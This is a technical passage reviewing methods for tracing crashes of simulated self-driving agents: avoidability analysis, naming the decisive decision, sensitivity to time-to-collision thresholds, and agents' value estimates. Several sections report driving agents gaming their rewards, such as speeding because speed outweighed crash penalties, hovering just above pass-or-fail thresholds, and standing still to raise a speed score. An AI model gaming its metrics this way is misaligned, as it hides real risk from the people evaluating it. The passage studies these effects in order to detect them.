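| Brake at 6 m/s² | 2.75 s | 2 s | 2.7 s |
| Brake at 8 m/s², built up over 0.4 s | 2.87 s | 2 s | 2.8 s |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 3.06 s | 3 s | 3.0 s |
| Brake or steer at 6 m/s² | 3.18 s | 3 s | 3.1 s |
| Brake or steer at 8 m/s² | 3.29 s | 3 s | 3.2 s |

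The steering figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the car were a point that could slide sideways and the next lane were free. A real car has to turn first, and how soon it clears the obstacle depends on its grip and on its heading, rotation and wheel angle when the manoeuvre starts. Kovaceva and colleagues compared four vehicle models and found that the three simpler ones, including the point model, gave inaccurate times under some conditions. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also includes controlled drifting, a manoeuvre that can work on slippery roads or in gaps too narrow for ordinary steering.

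Testing a few named manoeuvres can show that an escape existed but not that none did, because some untested combination of braking and steering might have worked. In *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*, Söntges, Koschi and Althoff calculate a region that contains every position the car could reach, and from it a time after which no evasive manoeuvre can exist. The moment the crash became unavoidable lies between the latest time at which a tested manoeuvre works and this upper bound. If both times fall between the same two consecutive decisions, the analyst can identify the last decision at which the crash was still avoidable, even without knowing the exact moment.

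The agent's actions still matter after the crash becomes unavoidable. If it brakes at 8 m/s² from 3.5 seconds, it hits the car at a closing speed of about 10 m/s instead of 15. *FREA* (2024), a method for generating dangerous scenarios, records how far apart the vehicles are when the crash first becomes unavoidable, and what share of the drive towards the collision comes after that point. In the example, if the agent can only brake at 8 m/s², these are 14.1 metres and 23%. The share would be smaller if the log had started earlier, so the distance is better for comparing crashes.

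### Comparing the action with the alternatives

The last step is to check which other actions would have prevented the crash. In the example, an agent in GPUDrive has seven accelerations to choose from. At 0 and 1 seconds, braking at either 2.67 or 4 m/s² would have prevented the crash, provided the agent kept braking. At 2 seconds only braking at 4 m/s² would have worked, and at 3 seconds none of the seven would. A car with better brakes could still have stopped in time at 3 seconds, but this agent had no action for braking harder than 4 m/s².

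*DriveFoundry* (2026) separates two kinds of failure for a driving system that generates a set of candidate actions and then picks one. Part of the loss arises because the set does not contain the best feasible action, and the rest because the system does not pick the best candidate in the set. Retraining the agent to choose better would help with the second part, but the first requires a better set of actions.

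A common score for a decision is its *regret*, the reward of the best action in hindsight minus the reward of the action taken. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) describes two scenes in which regret does not show which decision was worse. Regret can help rank the options within one scene, but it may therefore be unreliable for ranking crashes.

### The choice to drive at 25 m/s

Driving more slowly would have given the agent more time. At 20 m/s, with the same 60-metre gap, the impact would come at 6 seconds, and braking at 8 m/s² would prevent it if the braking began by 5.4 seconds. But an agent that never brakes would still crash at any speed above 10 m/s. Choosing 25 rather than 20 m/s therefore affected when the crash happened and how hard the impact was, but not whether it happened.

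In other situations the outcome depends on the agent's speed. Suppose the car ahead is stationary, and the agent can see vehicles only within 50 metres and brake at no more than 4 m/s², as in the experiments of Cornelisse and colleagues. At 25 m/s it needs 78 metres to stop, so if it has no room to steer, the crash is unavoidable when the car first appears in its observation. The last decision that could have prevented the crash came earlier, when the agent had no sign of the car. The mistake was to drive too fast for the distance it could see, since at 20 m/s or less it could have stopped.

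A test for avoidability can therefore cover what the agent observed as well as what the car could do. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) calls a collision avoidable if both the camera and the laser scanner detected the other road user in at least 90% of the 60 frames before the impact, or about 2.7 of the last 3 seconds. The paper treats this as enough time to react at 3 m/s. It would not be enough at 25 m/s, because a car braking at 8 m/s² would take 3.1 seconds to stop.

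An agent may have learned to drive fast because its reward favoured speed. Rachum and colleagues describe a highway agent that first learned to slow down and keep to the right-hand lane. After about four million training steps, it began to drive faster and crashed more often, but the reward for speed outweighed the penalties. If the agent in the example learned its speed this way, the decision not to brake still explains the crash, but correcting only that decision would leave an agent that drives fast and depends on braking late.

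### Searching all manoeuvres at once

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, find the moment when a collision becomes unavoidable. At each point in a recording, their program looks for any sequence of braking, accelerating and steering that would keep the car clear of the other vehicles for the next two seconds, given where those vehicles actually went. If there is none, the collision is unavoidable from that point. The method doesn't require a list of manoeuvres in advance.

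The two seconds consist of 20 steps. The program has to find 20 actions u(0), …, u(19), each made up of a forward and a sideways acceleration, that meet three conditions:

- s(t+1) = A s(t) + B u(t), where s is the car's position, speed and heading. This equation says how the car moves in response to each action.
- G u(t) ≤ h, which limits the combined acceleration to what the tyres can provide. A car that is braking as hard as it can has no grip left for steering.
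- ‖p(t) − q(t)‖ ≥ 2δ for every point p on the car and q on another vehicle. The program represents each vehicle by three circles of radius δ, and these points are their centres.

Mathematicians call this a *feasibility problem* because any solution is acceptable. The escape the program finds need not be the most comfortable one or the one a good driver would choose.

The circles make the vehicles slightly too large. With the published values (a radius of 1.3 metres and centres 1.75 metres apart), they cover an area 6.1 metres long and 2.6 metres wide, while the vehicles measure 5 by 2 metres. Two cars in the same lane therefore count as colliding when they are still 1.1 metres apart. In the 25 m/s example, this moves the limit for braking at 8 m/s² from 3.06 to 2.99 seconds. If braking were the only option and the agent decided once a second, the last decision that could avoid the crash would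 move from 3 to 2 seconds.

Yan and colleagues used the method to test safety metrics, on the principle that a good metric should give a warning no later than the moment a crash becomes unavoidable. A reinforcement-learning agent drove 5,050 trips of 400 metres on a straight three-lane motorway in SUMO, and 50 trips ended in a crash. The other vehicles' behaviour came from a model of real driving, but the researchers made some of them behave adversarially to obtain enough crashes. The crashes may therefore be weaker evidence of the agent's habits than crashes in ordinary traffic would be.

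They compared TTC, MPrISM and the PEGASUS Criticality Metric, from a German research project. The PEGASUS metric assumes that other vehicles keep their speed and heading, and calculates how hard the agent would have to brake or steer to stay safe. In the cases below, TTC and MPrISM triggered a warning below 1 second, and the PEGASUS metric did so at a required acceleration of 8 m/s² or more. The last case is a real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which one driver failed to give way.

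| Situation | Crash? | TTC | PEGASUS metric | MPrISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent overtakes a car in the next lane | No | No warning | No warning | False alarm |
| Car moves into the lane beside the agent | No | No warning | No warning | False alarm |
| Car cuts in front of the agent | Yes | Missed | Missed | Warning at the unavoidable moment |
| Agent and car move into the same lane | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed |
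| Roundabout | Yes | Missed | Warning 0.5 s before | Warning 0.7 s before |

TTC missed the cut-in because the other car was not yet in the agent's lane. The PEGASUS metric missed it because the car moved over more sharply than its heading had suggested. When both vehicles moved into the same lane, MPrISM failed because it represents each vehicle by a single circle, which did not cover the corners that touched.

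Across all trips, MPrISM had the highest *recall*, the share of dangerous moments that a metric detects. Its *precision*, the share of its warnings that were correct, was generally lower than that of the other two metrics. The PEGASUS metric had higher recall than TTC at similar precision. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MPrISM because it counts every warning during a trip without a crash as false, including warnings of near misses.

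The missed cases matter most when tracing a crash. An analyst who looked for the first moment with a TTC below 1 second would find nothing in the log of the cut-in, although the crash was already unavoidable. An analyst can use a KPI series to decide where to look, but needs the paths of all the vehicles to find when the crash became unavoidable.

### Hindsight and drivers who do not respond

Yan and colleagues' program uses later events that the agent could not have known about. Suppose the agent can avoid a car ahead only by swerving left, where another vehicle is in the way but turns off a second later. The program may find an escape that starts the swerve while that vehicle is still there, but the agent would have had to gamble on it leaving. A crash labelled "avoidable" therefore had a way out, but a sensible driver might not have taken it.

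The program also assumes that other road users would have moved exactly as they did, whatever the agent had done. The researchers consider this reasonable for a short period, but it can make the program misjudge whether a crash was avoidable. If the agent had braked earlier, a driver who was cutting in might have had room to finish the manoeuvre safely, so some crashes classed as unavoidable could have been avoided. If the agent had swerved, a driver in the next lane might have swerved the same way, and the agent would still have crashed.

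When fewer than two seconds of the log remain, the program extends the other vehicles' paths in a straight line at constant speed. If a log ends at the impact and the program tests a moment one second earlier, half of the two seconds it examines is therefore a forecast. The published version also has no constraint that keeps the car on the road, so driving into a ditch would count as an escape, though the researchers say such a constraint is easy to add.

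Two seconds may be too short for a fast approach. At a closing speed above 16 m/s, braking at 8 m/s² takes more than two seconds to match the speed of the car ahead. The program can then count a manoeuvre as avoiding the crash when it only delays the crash past the two-second limit, and so place the moment the crash became unavoidable slightly too late.

When other drivers might respond in several ways, the moment at which a crash becomes unavoidable is less exact. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), which applies reinforcement learning to hospital care, defines two useful terms: a *dead-end* state, from which a bad outcome is certain whatever the treatment, and a *rescue* state, from which the right series of treatments makes a good outcome certain. Between the two are states in which the outcome depends partly on chance. A crash can also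 have such a period, when the agent could still have escaped, but only if another driver had helped.

### Three rules for naming "the" decision

Several decisions usually contribute to a crash. The agent in the example could have prevented it at 0, 1, 2 or 3 seconds, so an analyst who names one of them needs a rule for choosing. Three possible rules give different answers:

| Rule | Decision in the 25 m/s example | What the answer depends on |
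|---|---|---|
| Last avoidable decision | 3 s, or 2 s with weaker brakes | What the car can do and how often the agent decides |
| First departure from a norm | Before the log begins, or 0 s | The norm and its parameters |
| Largest rise in crash probability | 2 s, 3 s or none | How the agent would have driven afterwards |

Tracing a crash to the last avoidable decision requires the fewest assumptions about how people ought to drive, but it tends to select late moments, when the agent may have had only one difficult way out. At 3 seconds, the agent has to brake at 7.5 m/s² or more to avoid the crash, whereas at 0 seconds 1.9 m/s² is enough. A developer who wants to prevent similar crashes would probably do better to correct the earlier decision.

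The last decision a better agent would have made differently may come after the crash has become unavoidable. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) compared an agent in CARLA with versions of it that had not learned from some of its bad experiences. For each failed drive, they searched the last ten decisions, covering two seconds, for the last one where the original agent would have acted differently. They then let the original agent take over at that point, and it reached its goal in three of nine drives. In the other six, the takeover came between one and four steps before the car left the road, which was too late. Nine drives are a small sample, but they are enough to show that a better action does not always prevent the crash.

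The second rule is to find the first time the agent broke a norm, such as a speed limit or a required following distance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines one such norm, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must be braking at rate b or harder by the end of its response time. If it isn't, and it hits the car ahead, the rear car is responsible.

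With Hasuo's example values, including b = 4 m/s², the safe distance is 83 metres, but the gap is 60 metres when the log begins. If both cars' speeds were constant before then, the agent should have started braking 1.25 seconds before the first entry. With b = 6 m/s², the safe distance is 56 metres, and the agent should have been braking by 0.57 seconds. An agent that decides once a second would break this rule through the action it chose at 0 seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these parameters, and that b can be larger for an automated car because it can brake more effectively than a typical human driver.

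This rule can identify a mistake while there is still plenty of time to correct it, but it doesn't always give an answer, since an agent can follow RSS and still crash if another driver does not behave as RSS assumes. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) notes that, because of delays, the moment from which a car can be to blame may differ between the two cars. It also leaves as an open problem whether every accident has at least one responsible party. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS can assign responsibility to a driver whose departure from the prescribed response benefited other road users.

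The third rule names the decision that raised the probability of a crash most. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, provide a mathematical basis for it. They show that the return G of an episode can be written as

G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ (A_t + γ B_t),

where V(s₀) is the average return from the starting state. A_t is the effect of the agent's action at step t, compared with what the agent does on average in that state. B_t is the effect of what the environment did next, compared with what it does on average. Pan and Schölkopf call these effects skill and luck.

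To apply this to crashes, an analyst can count a crash as 1 and any other outcome as 0, and leave out the discounting. V is then the probability of a crash, and each A_t is how much one of the agent's decisions raised or lowered it. If another driver unexpectedly cuts in, the resulting rise appears in B_t and is not attributed to the agent.

Suppose the agent in the example sometimes brakes. It usually does so at 2 seconds and seldom at any other time, and once it has started, it keeps braking at 8 m/s². This time it did not brake at all:

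| Decision | Chance of braking | Crash probability before | Crash probability after not braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10% | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| 1 s | 10% | 8.1% | 9% |
| 2 s | 90% | 9% | 90% |
| 3 s | 10% | 90% | 100% |

The decision at 2 seconds raised the probability of a crash by 81 percentage points, so the rule selects it, even though the agent could still have prevented the crash a second later. This seems reasonable, because the agent rarely failed to brake at 2 seconds and was unlikely to correct the mistake when it did.

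The rule selects no decision for an agent that never brakes, because the agent's crash probability is already 100% at the start of the log and no decision raises it. The analysis therefore misses the agent's worst fault, its failure to brake, because that fault is constant.

An analyst can avoid this by comparing each action with the best one available and assuming ideal driving afterwards, as *DriveFoundry* does. The crash probability then stays at zero until the agent fails to brake at 3 seconds, when it jumps to 100%. The rule now selects the last decision that could have prevented the crash, so the two rules differ only when the analyst accounts for the agent's own later behaviour.

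The recorded positions and speeds do not contain these probabilities. To estimate them, an analyst needs either the agent's own predictions of its return, if the developers saved them, or many simulated continuations from each decision.

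## How much depends on where the thresholds are set?

Time-to-collision (TTC) changes smoothly, so analysts count dangerous incidents by choosing a cut-off and treating every reading below it as an incident (or above it, for required deceleration). A *threshold artefact* is an incident that appears or disappears because of where the cut-off is set.

### One crash, four cut-offs

In the 25 m/s example, TTC falls steadily from 4 seconds to zero. If the car can brake at 8 m/s², the crash becomes unavoidable at 3.06 seconds. The table shows when four cut-offs would raise an alarm.

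| TTC cut-off | Reached at | Time left to start braking | Braking needed | First alarm with one reading a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 1.06 s | 3.75 m/s² | 2 s |
| 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 0.56 s | 5 m/s² | 3 s |
| 1.0 s | 3.0 s | 0.06 s | 7.5 m/s² | 3 s |
| 0.5 s | 3.5 s | None (0.44 s too late) | 15 m/s² | 4 s, at the impact |

With a cut-off of 0.5 seconds, the incident begins too late for braking or steering at 8 m/s² to prevent the crash. An analyst who starts reading the log there will see an agent with no good options and may conclude that it did nothing wrong. If the brakes provide only 6 m/s², the alarm at 1.0 seconds is also too late.

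A fixed TTC cut-off represents a different level of danger at each closing speed, because the deceleration needed to avoid a collision is Δv / (2 × TTC), where Δv is the closing speed. At a cut-off of 1.5 seconds, a car closing at 15 m/s needs to brake at 5 m/s². A car in a queue that creeps towards the next one at 1 m/s from 1.4 metres away also falls below the cut-off, and each event counts as one incident, but the car in the queue needs to brake at only 0.36 m/s². With a cut-off of 0.5 seconds, a car that can brake at no more than 8 m/s² can no longer avoid a collision by braking when it reaches the threshold if the closing speed exceeds 8 m/s.

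A cut-off on required deceleration avoids this problem, as long as it matches the formula used to calculate that deceleration. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* uses a cut-off of 3.3 m/s² from earlier literature, but its formula gives values twice as high as the standard one. In the example, that formula already gives 3.75 m/s² at the start, so the whole log would count as dangerous. The standard formula reaches 3.3 m/s² only after 1.7 seconds.

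### Between the readings

With one reading a second, the cut-offs of 1.5 and 1.0 seconds trigger the alarm at the same moment, as the last column of the table shows. The comparison sign can also matter. The reading at 2 seconds is exactly 2.0, so a program that tests for "below 2.0" instead of "2.0 or below" raises its first alarm a second later.

Slow sampling can also hide a near miss. Suppose the agent does brake at 8 m/s², starting at 3.0 seconds, and comes within 0.94 metres of the other car without touching it. TTC keeps falling after braking starts, because at first the gap shrinks faster, in proportion, than the closing speed. It reaches its minimum of 0.48 seconds about 1.4 seconds after braking starts, and is below 0.5 seconds only from 4.25 to 4.5 seconds. With a cut-off of 0.5 seconds, the drive counts as unsafe at ten readings a second but safe at one reading a second, which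 gives 1.0, then 0.57, then infinity. TTC first drops below the cut-off 1.25 seconds after the agent decided to brake, so the lowest TTC is a poor guide to which decision mattered.

The logging rate also affects counts. If the agent never brakes, TTC stays below 1.5 seconds for the last second and a half before the crash. A program that counts each reading below the threshold as an incident will report about 15 incidents at ten readings a second and one or two at one reading a second, for the same encounter.

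### Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 4 seconds

*PRISA* (Bang, Abubakr and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses roadside laser scanners to count conflicts at intersections. The data come from ordinary traffic rather than trained agents, but the same counting method would work on a simulator's log. Five times a second, the program compares each moving vehicle with the one ahead and records a conflict if TTC is below the cut-off. The researchers tried eight cut-offs at two intersections from the public data set R-LiViT and one in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The table gives the number of conflicts, with conflicts per 100 frames in brackets.

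| TTC cut-off | Intersection 2 | Intersection 3 | Chattanooga |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 192 (18.3) | 168 (14.0) | 169 (5.6) |
| 1.0 s | 406 (38.7) | 520 (43.3) | 753 (25.1) |
| 1.5 s | 597 (56.9) | 800 (66.7) | 1,190 (39.7) |
| 2.0 s | 756 (72.0) | 1,041 (86.8) | 1,553 (51.8) |
| 2.5 s | 915 (87.1) | 1,232 (102.7) | 1,944 (64.8) |
| 3.0 s | 1,082 (103.0) | 1,359 (113.3) | 2,320 (77.3) |
| 3.5 s | 1,232 (117.3) | 1,479 (123.3) | 2,595 (86.5) |
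| 4.0 s | 1,353 (128.9) | 1,575 (131.3) | 2,861 (95.4) |

The count grows sevenfold at Intersection 2 and seventeenfold in Chattanooga from the first row to the last. Intersection 2 has a higher conflict rate than Intersection 3 at the 0.5-second cut-off, but a lower one at every other cut-off. The ranking of two driving agents could also change with the cut-off.

These figures are counts of readings rather than encounters, so one pair of vehicles can be counted several times. At a cut-off of 1.5 seconds, the 597 conflicts at Intersection 2 involved 284 pairs, and the 800 at Intersection 3 involved 307. That makes 27 pairs per 100 frames at Intersection 2 and 26 at Intersection 3, so counting pairs reverses the order again. In Chattanooga there were 257 pairs, each appearing 4.6 times on average. The scanners there supplied ten frames a second, and the researchers used half of them. Using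 all the frames would have roughly doubled the number of conflicts but hardly changed the number of pairs.

Bang and colleagues chose a cut-off of 1.5 seconds because it is a common criterion and gives fewer than one conflict per frame at every site. A cut-off of 2.0 seconds also keeps conflicts below that level. The number of conflicts per frame also depends on how many vehicles are in view, so a busier intersection would need a lower cut-off even if people drove the same way.

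For crossing paths, the same system forecasts 2.4 seconds of movement and calculates the post-encroachment time from the forecast. The cut-off hardly changes the number of conflicts, which at Intersection 2 rises only from 597 at 0.5 seconds to 639 at 2.4 seconds. Some of these are false alarms with values at or near zero, so lowering the cut-off can't remove them. If neither road user leaves the shared area before the forecast ends, the program sets the value to zero. The forecast also tends to project turning or slowing vehicles straight ahead, into traffic they would never have met. Many of the conflicts between pedestrians and cyclists involve people who are travelling side by side.

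### Moving it from 2.5 to 6.5 seconds

Hou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *On the quantification of the spatiotemporal impact*, studied 228 lane changes in recorded Japanese traffic. They measured how much each lane change increased the following vehicles' exposure to a TTC below the cut-off, summed over all affected vehicles. The table shows the average increase and the share of lane changes with any increase.

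| TTC cut-off | Lane joined: average | Lane joined: share | Lane left: average | Lane left: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 5.5% | 16.2% | 0.4% | 8.8% |
| 3.5 s | 6.6% | 20.6% | 1.1% | 14.0% |
| 4.5 s | 4.6% | 25.4% | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| 5.5 s | 4.2% | 28.9% | 2.8% | 23.7% |
| 6.5 s | 6.2% | 32.9% | 2.8% | 26.3% |

The share of lane changes that seem to increase danger rises each time the cut-off is raised. The average increase in unsafe time in the lane the car joins does not rise with every step, because a higher cut-off adds unsafe time to the baseline as well as to the period after the lane change. At every cut-off, the average increase is larger in the lane the car joins than in the lane it leaves, so that finding does not depend on the choice of threshold. However, the ratio between the two falls from about 14 to 1 at 2.5 seconds to 1.5 to 1 at 5.5 seconds.

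### Where the cut-offs come from

Hou and colleagues use 4.5 seconds for their main results, a value they chose with reference to earlier studies. Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) use 0.5 seconds for "unsafe" and 1.0 second for a near miss in *AgentDrive*, a benchmark with 300,000 computer-generated driving scenarios. They describe these values as consistent with established standards in traffic safety analysis but do not name one. With the 4.5-second threshold, the agent in the 25 m/s example counts as in danger from the first line of the log, whereas with the 0.5-second threshold it does not count as unsafe until the crash is already unavoidable.

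*AgentDrive* labels a drive unsafe if it includes a collision, a red-light violation or a TTC below 0.5 seconds. Otherwise, the label depends on what the agent did at traffic lights. An agent whose TTC fell to 0.6 seconds, but which stopped at a red light and crossed on green, is therefore labelled as reaching its goal safely. The labels do not use the near-miss cut-off. Ferrag and colleagues intend them for training other models, which would learn the same boundary.

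The way the program measures distance also shifts the boundary. The published formula divides the difference between the two vehicles' positions by the closing speed. If these positions are the centres of cars 5 metres long, the result at the moment of contact is 5/Δv, not zero. At closing speeds below 10 m/s, it would never fall below 0.5 seconds, so the program could not flag a near miss, however close. Rule checks have similar problems. For example, CARLA's tests for red lights and stop signs are loosely defined.

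### Curves and time filters

The simplest remedy is to report the results for every cut-off, as Bang and colleagues do. Their table shows a reversal that is not visible in any single row. For an individual crash, the analyst can print the whole TTC series without a cut-off. The analyst must still judge which part of the series matters, though, and the series misses any danger that TTC does not capture. For example, the two cars driving 5 metres apart at 30 m/s produce no incident at any TTC cut-off.

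Another remedy is to ignore readings that do not last. Hou and colleagues tested such a filter when deciding which vehicles a lane change had affected. They measured how far each vehicle's progress deviated from that of a vehicle ahead, and required the deviation to last longer than any similar one before the lane change. In stretches of traffic without a lane change, where every detection is false, they wrongly classed 31.5% of vehicles as affected with the filter and 84.4% without it. Requiring the deviation to last one second longer reduced this to 21.4%, but it also reduced the share of vehicles detected after real lane changes from 79.8% to 63.2%. In a crash log, a time filter would also delay the alarm and could remove a dip as short as the quarter-second one in the near miss above.

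*Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* tries to take account of both depth and duration. Its building block is an artificial neuron with a running total,

U_t = β U_{t−1} + I_t,

where I_t is the current danger reading and β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly earlier readings fade. The neuron signals danger when U reaches a threshold, which can happen after one very bad reading or a long run of mediocre ones. The researchers recorded nine people in a driving simulator and trained a small network of these neurons to signal when each person braked. It matched some braking that fixed cut-offs missed, but it also missed some braking and sometimes signalled when nobody braked. The researchers trained a separate network for each person and did not test it on new drives, so the results say little about how it would perform on another driver's log.

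### Extreme value theory

Estimating crash rates from near misses with extreme value theory also requires a cut-off τ, which decides which conflicts enter the fit (the *peaks-over-threshold* method). The estimated probability that such a conflict ends in a crash is

R = (1 + ξτ/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ describes the spread of the values and ξ the shape of the curve towards its extreme end. Multiplying R by the number of observation periods in a year gives the predicted crashes per year. The analyst chooses τ from plots, looking for a value around which the estimates of σ and ξ remain stable.

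In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) compared crash frequencies predicted from simulated conflicts with police records from five intersections in Leeds. They simulated an hour of traffic at each intersection five times with drivers that follow fixed rules and five times with drivers whose behaviour a model had learned from recorded traffic. With the learned drivers, the best threshold varied between repeats of the same hour, ranging from 0.9 to 1.4 seconds at one intersection.

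When Liu and colleagues fitted each hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the real crash rates. When they pooled the five hours before fitting, three did. With rule-based drivers, none of the predictions fell within the intervals, and the fitted shape made the estimates invalid at four of the five intersections. Counting the learned drivers' simulated crashes directly, which requires no cut-off, gave 47,304 crashes a year at an intersection that really has fewer than three.

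Five correct predictions out of five is weaker support than it sounds, because the confidence intervals for the observed crash rates are wide. One intersection had three crashes in three years, so any prediction from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year counts as correct. For that intersection, the separate fits predicted 1.79 crashes a year and the pooled fit predicted 0.01, using the same simulations.

Such a gap can arise because, when ξ is negative, as in all these fits, the curve ends at a TTC of τ + σ/ξ and lower TTCs have a probability of zero. The pooled fit for that intersection (τ = 1.4, σ = 0.40, ξ = −0.28) ends almost exactly at a TTC of zero, so a slight change in any of the three numbers can determine whether the fit allows crashes. At another intersection, the pooled curve ends at about 0.2 seconds and therefore predicts no crashes, although the police recorded some there.

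*Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) warns that an arbitrary cut-off can bias these estimates. It fits one curve to ordinary conflicts and another to extreme ones, and estimates the point where they meet at the same time as the other parameters. The analyst no longer has to judge the threshold from plots, but still has to choose a shape for the first curve. The study tested five models on conflicts from three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, and one model predicted crashes better than the others.

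### Thresholds from drivers' behaviour

Al-Haideri, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety*, object that a statistically rare TTC is not necessarily one that drivers treat as dangerous. Some low values come from deliberate, controlled manoeuvres, which may have little in common with the errors that cause crashes. They instead look for the TTC at which drivers change how they drive.

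Their model assumes two kinds of behaviour, routine and defensive, which the data do not label (hence "latent classes"). It estimates the probability of defensive behaviour as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁/TTC))).

The model was fitted to cars at a roundabout, with braking, accelerating and turning used to infer which kind of behaviour was more likely. The threshold could be set where P is 50%, at TTC = −β₁/β₀, or where P changes fastest.

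| Threshold | Only cars on a collision course | All cars |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive behaviour changes fastest | 1.13 s | 0.83 s |
| Defensive behaviour reaches 50% | 1.99 s | 6.29 s |
| Extreme value theory | 1.57 s | 1.57 s |

The 50% point for TTC triples when the data include cars that were not on a collision course. For a version of TTC that allows for acceleration, it rises from 1.46 seconds to an implausible 34 seconds. Al-Haideri and colleagues also repeated the analysis on ten random samples, each with 80% of the data. The 50% point for TTC stayed between 1.94 and 2.11 seconds for cars on a collision course, but ranged from about 5.5 to 7.4 seconds for all cars. Resampling therefore shows how precise each estimate is, but not which data set is the right one.

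A threshold derived from human driving data describes the drivers in that data. It would be of little use for an agent that never brakes, since the agent's behaviour does not change at any TTC. It could show that an agent reacts later than people do, but not whether the crash was avoidable.

### Fixing the cut-off in advance

Analysts can also commit to a cut-off before they see the results, which prevents them from picking the value that favours their agent. The result still depends on the value, however. Fixing the cut-off at 0.5 seconds would have ranked Intersection 2 as more dangerous than Intersection 3, and fixing it at 1.0 second would have reversed the order. Analysts would also need to fix the logging rate, the comparison sign and the rule for merging readings into encounters, since each of these changed a result above.

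For avoidability, the cut-off can be derived from the available braking. To leave time to react, an alarm must come at a TTC of at least Δv/(2b) plus the reaction time, where Δv is the closing speed and b is the available braking. With b = 8 m/s² and half a second to react, this is 1.44 seconds in the 25 m/s example. Because the value depends on the closing speed, an analyst would have to set the cut-off as a formula instead of a single number.

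### When the cut-off is also a penalty

If developers build the cut-off into the reward, it can affect how the agent drives as well as the count. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for a low TTC among the rewards researchers use in CARLA. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), an agent's reward drops by 0.1 whenever its TTC is below a cut-off.

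With a cut-off of 1.5 seconds, this penalty is the same at a TTC of 1.4 seconds as at 0.3, and it is zero at 1.6. The agent gains nothing by keeping its TTC well above the cut-off, and if a narrower margin lets it arrive sooner, training will favour a TTC just above 1.5 seconds. An analyst who counts incidents using the same cut-off will find almost none. A histogram of the lowest TTC in each encounter would reveal the problem as a cluster just above the cut-off.

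*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* draws a new TTC cut-off between 0 and 10 seconds for each agent in each episode. Averaged over these draws, the penalty for a TTC of x seconds (up to 10) is 0.1 × (1 − x/10), which falls linearly as TTC increases. But each agent receives its own cut-off as an input, so it could still learn to keep its TTC just above it.

The clearest measurements of how driving changes while still passing a threshold concern comfort rather than TTC. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined Plan-R1, a driving planner trained first to imitate human drivers and then by reinforcement learning. Its reward included pass-or-fail limits on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. After the reinforcement learning, its overall driving score improved, but its average peak jerk along the direction of travel rose by 0.136 m/s³ in log-replay traffic and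 0.206 m/s³ in reactive traffic. The comfort pass rate barely reflected this slightly rougher ride, showing no clear change in log-replay traffic and falling by less than one percentage point in reactive traffic.

In NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second driving plans, Zhu and colleagues found that only 0.14% of results failed the comfort test. For the planners they checked more closely, the comfort reading closest to its limit averaged only about a third of that limit. The limits were so loose that they hardly constrained the planners. One of the test's six checks, on sideways acceleration, could never fail because the simulated car's reading was always zero.

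NAVSIM also scores TTC as pass or fail. According to *MomADv2* (2026), this part of the score drops from one to zero if TTC falls below the limit at any step in the four seconds. A plan that crosses the limit once by a hundredth of a second loses as much as one that stays far below it throughout. Several planners train on this score or a close variant, which gives them an incentive to keep TTC just above the limit. Zhu and colleagues did not measure the planners' TTC margins, so it is unknown whether the planners do this.

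Training on such a score doesn't always make the unmeasured parts of driving worse. NoRD, another planner in the study, improved its score and planned smoother paths, possibly because it chooses from a fixed set of trajectories derived from human driving. Zhu and colleagues found that replacing pass-or-fail comfort with a continuous score did not change the ranking of the planners they compared, although one version of the continuous score reduced the leading planner's advantage over its predecessor to 65%. They recommend reporting the continuous measurements alongside the pass rates.

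Developers can also make the reward continuous. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes simulated drivers that raised their speed score by standing still. The researchers replaced hard thresholds with an exponential decay, which kept a usable training signal for drivers close to a threshold. The drivers then responded to the safety setting by leaving more space and yielding. However, even a smooth penalty on TTC would not discourage an agent from following too closely at the same speed as the vehicle ahead.

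## What do the agent's own values and its training history add?

An analyst can use positions and speeds to show that braking would have prevented a crash, but not whether the agent had learned that braking was the better action. That requires the agent's internal values, which most simulators do not record unless developers add them to the log. To find out how the agent came to prefer the wrong action, the analyst also needs a record of its training.

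### Values, advantages and probabilities

An *action value*, Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the return it will receive if it takes action a in state s and then drives as usual. The *state value*, V(s), is the average of the action values, weighted by the probability that the agent takes each action. The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the action's *advantage*, which Pan and Schölkopf call skill.

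Training programs often log a different quantity that is also called the advantage. Rachum and colleagues define it as G_t − V(s_t), the actual return minus the return the agent predicted, so it includes luck. If another driver runs into the agent eight seconds into a drive, the returns from all the earlier steps fall, and the actions at five, six and seven seconds may all have a negative advantage even if none of them contributed to the crash.

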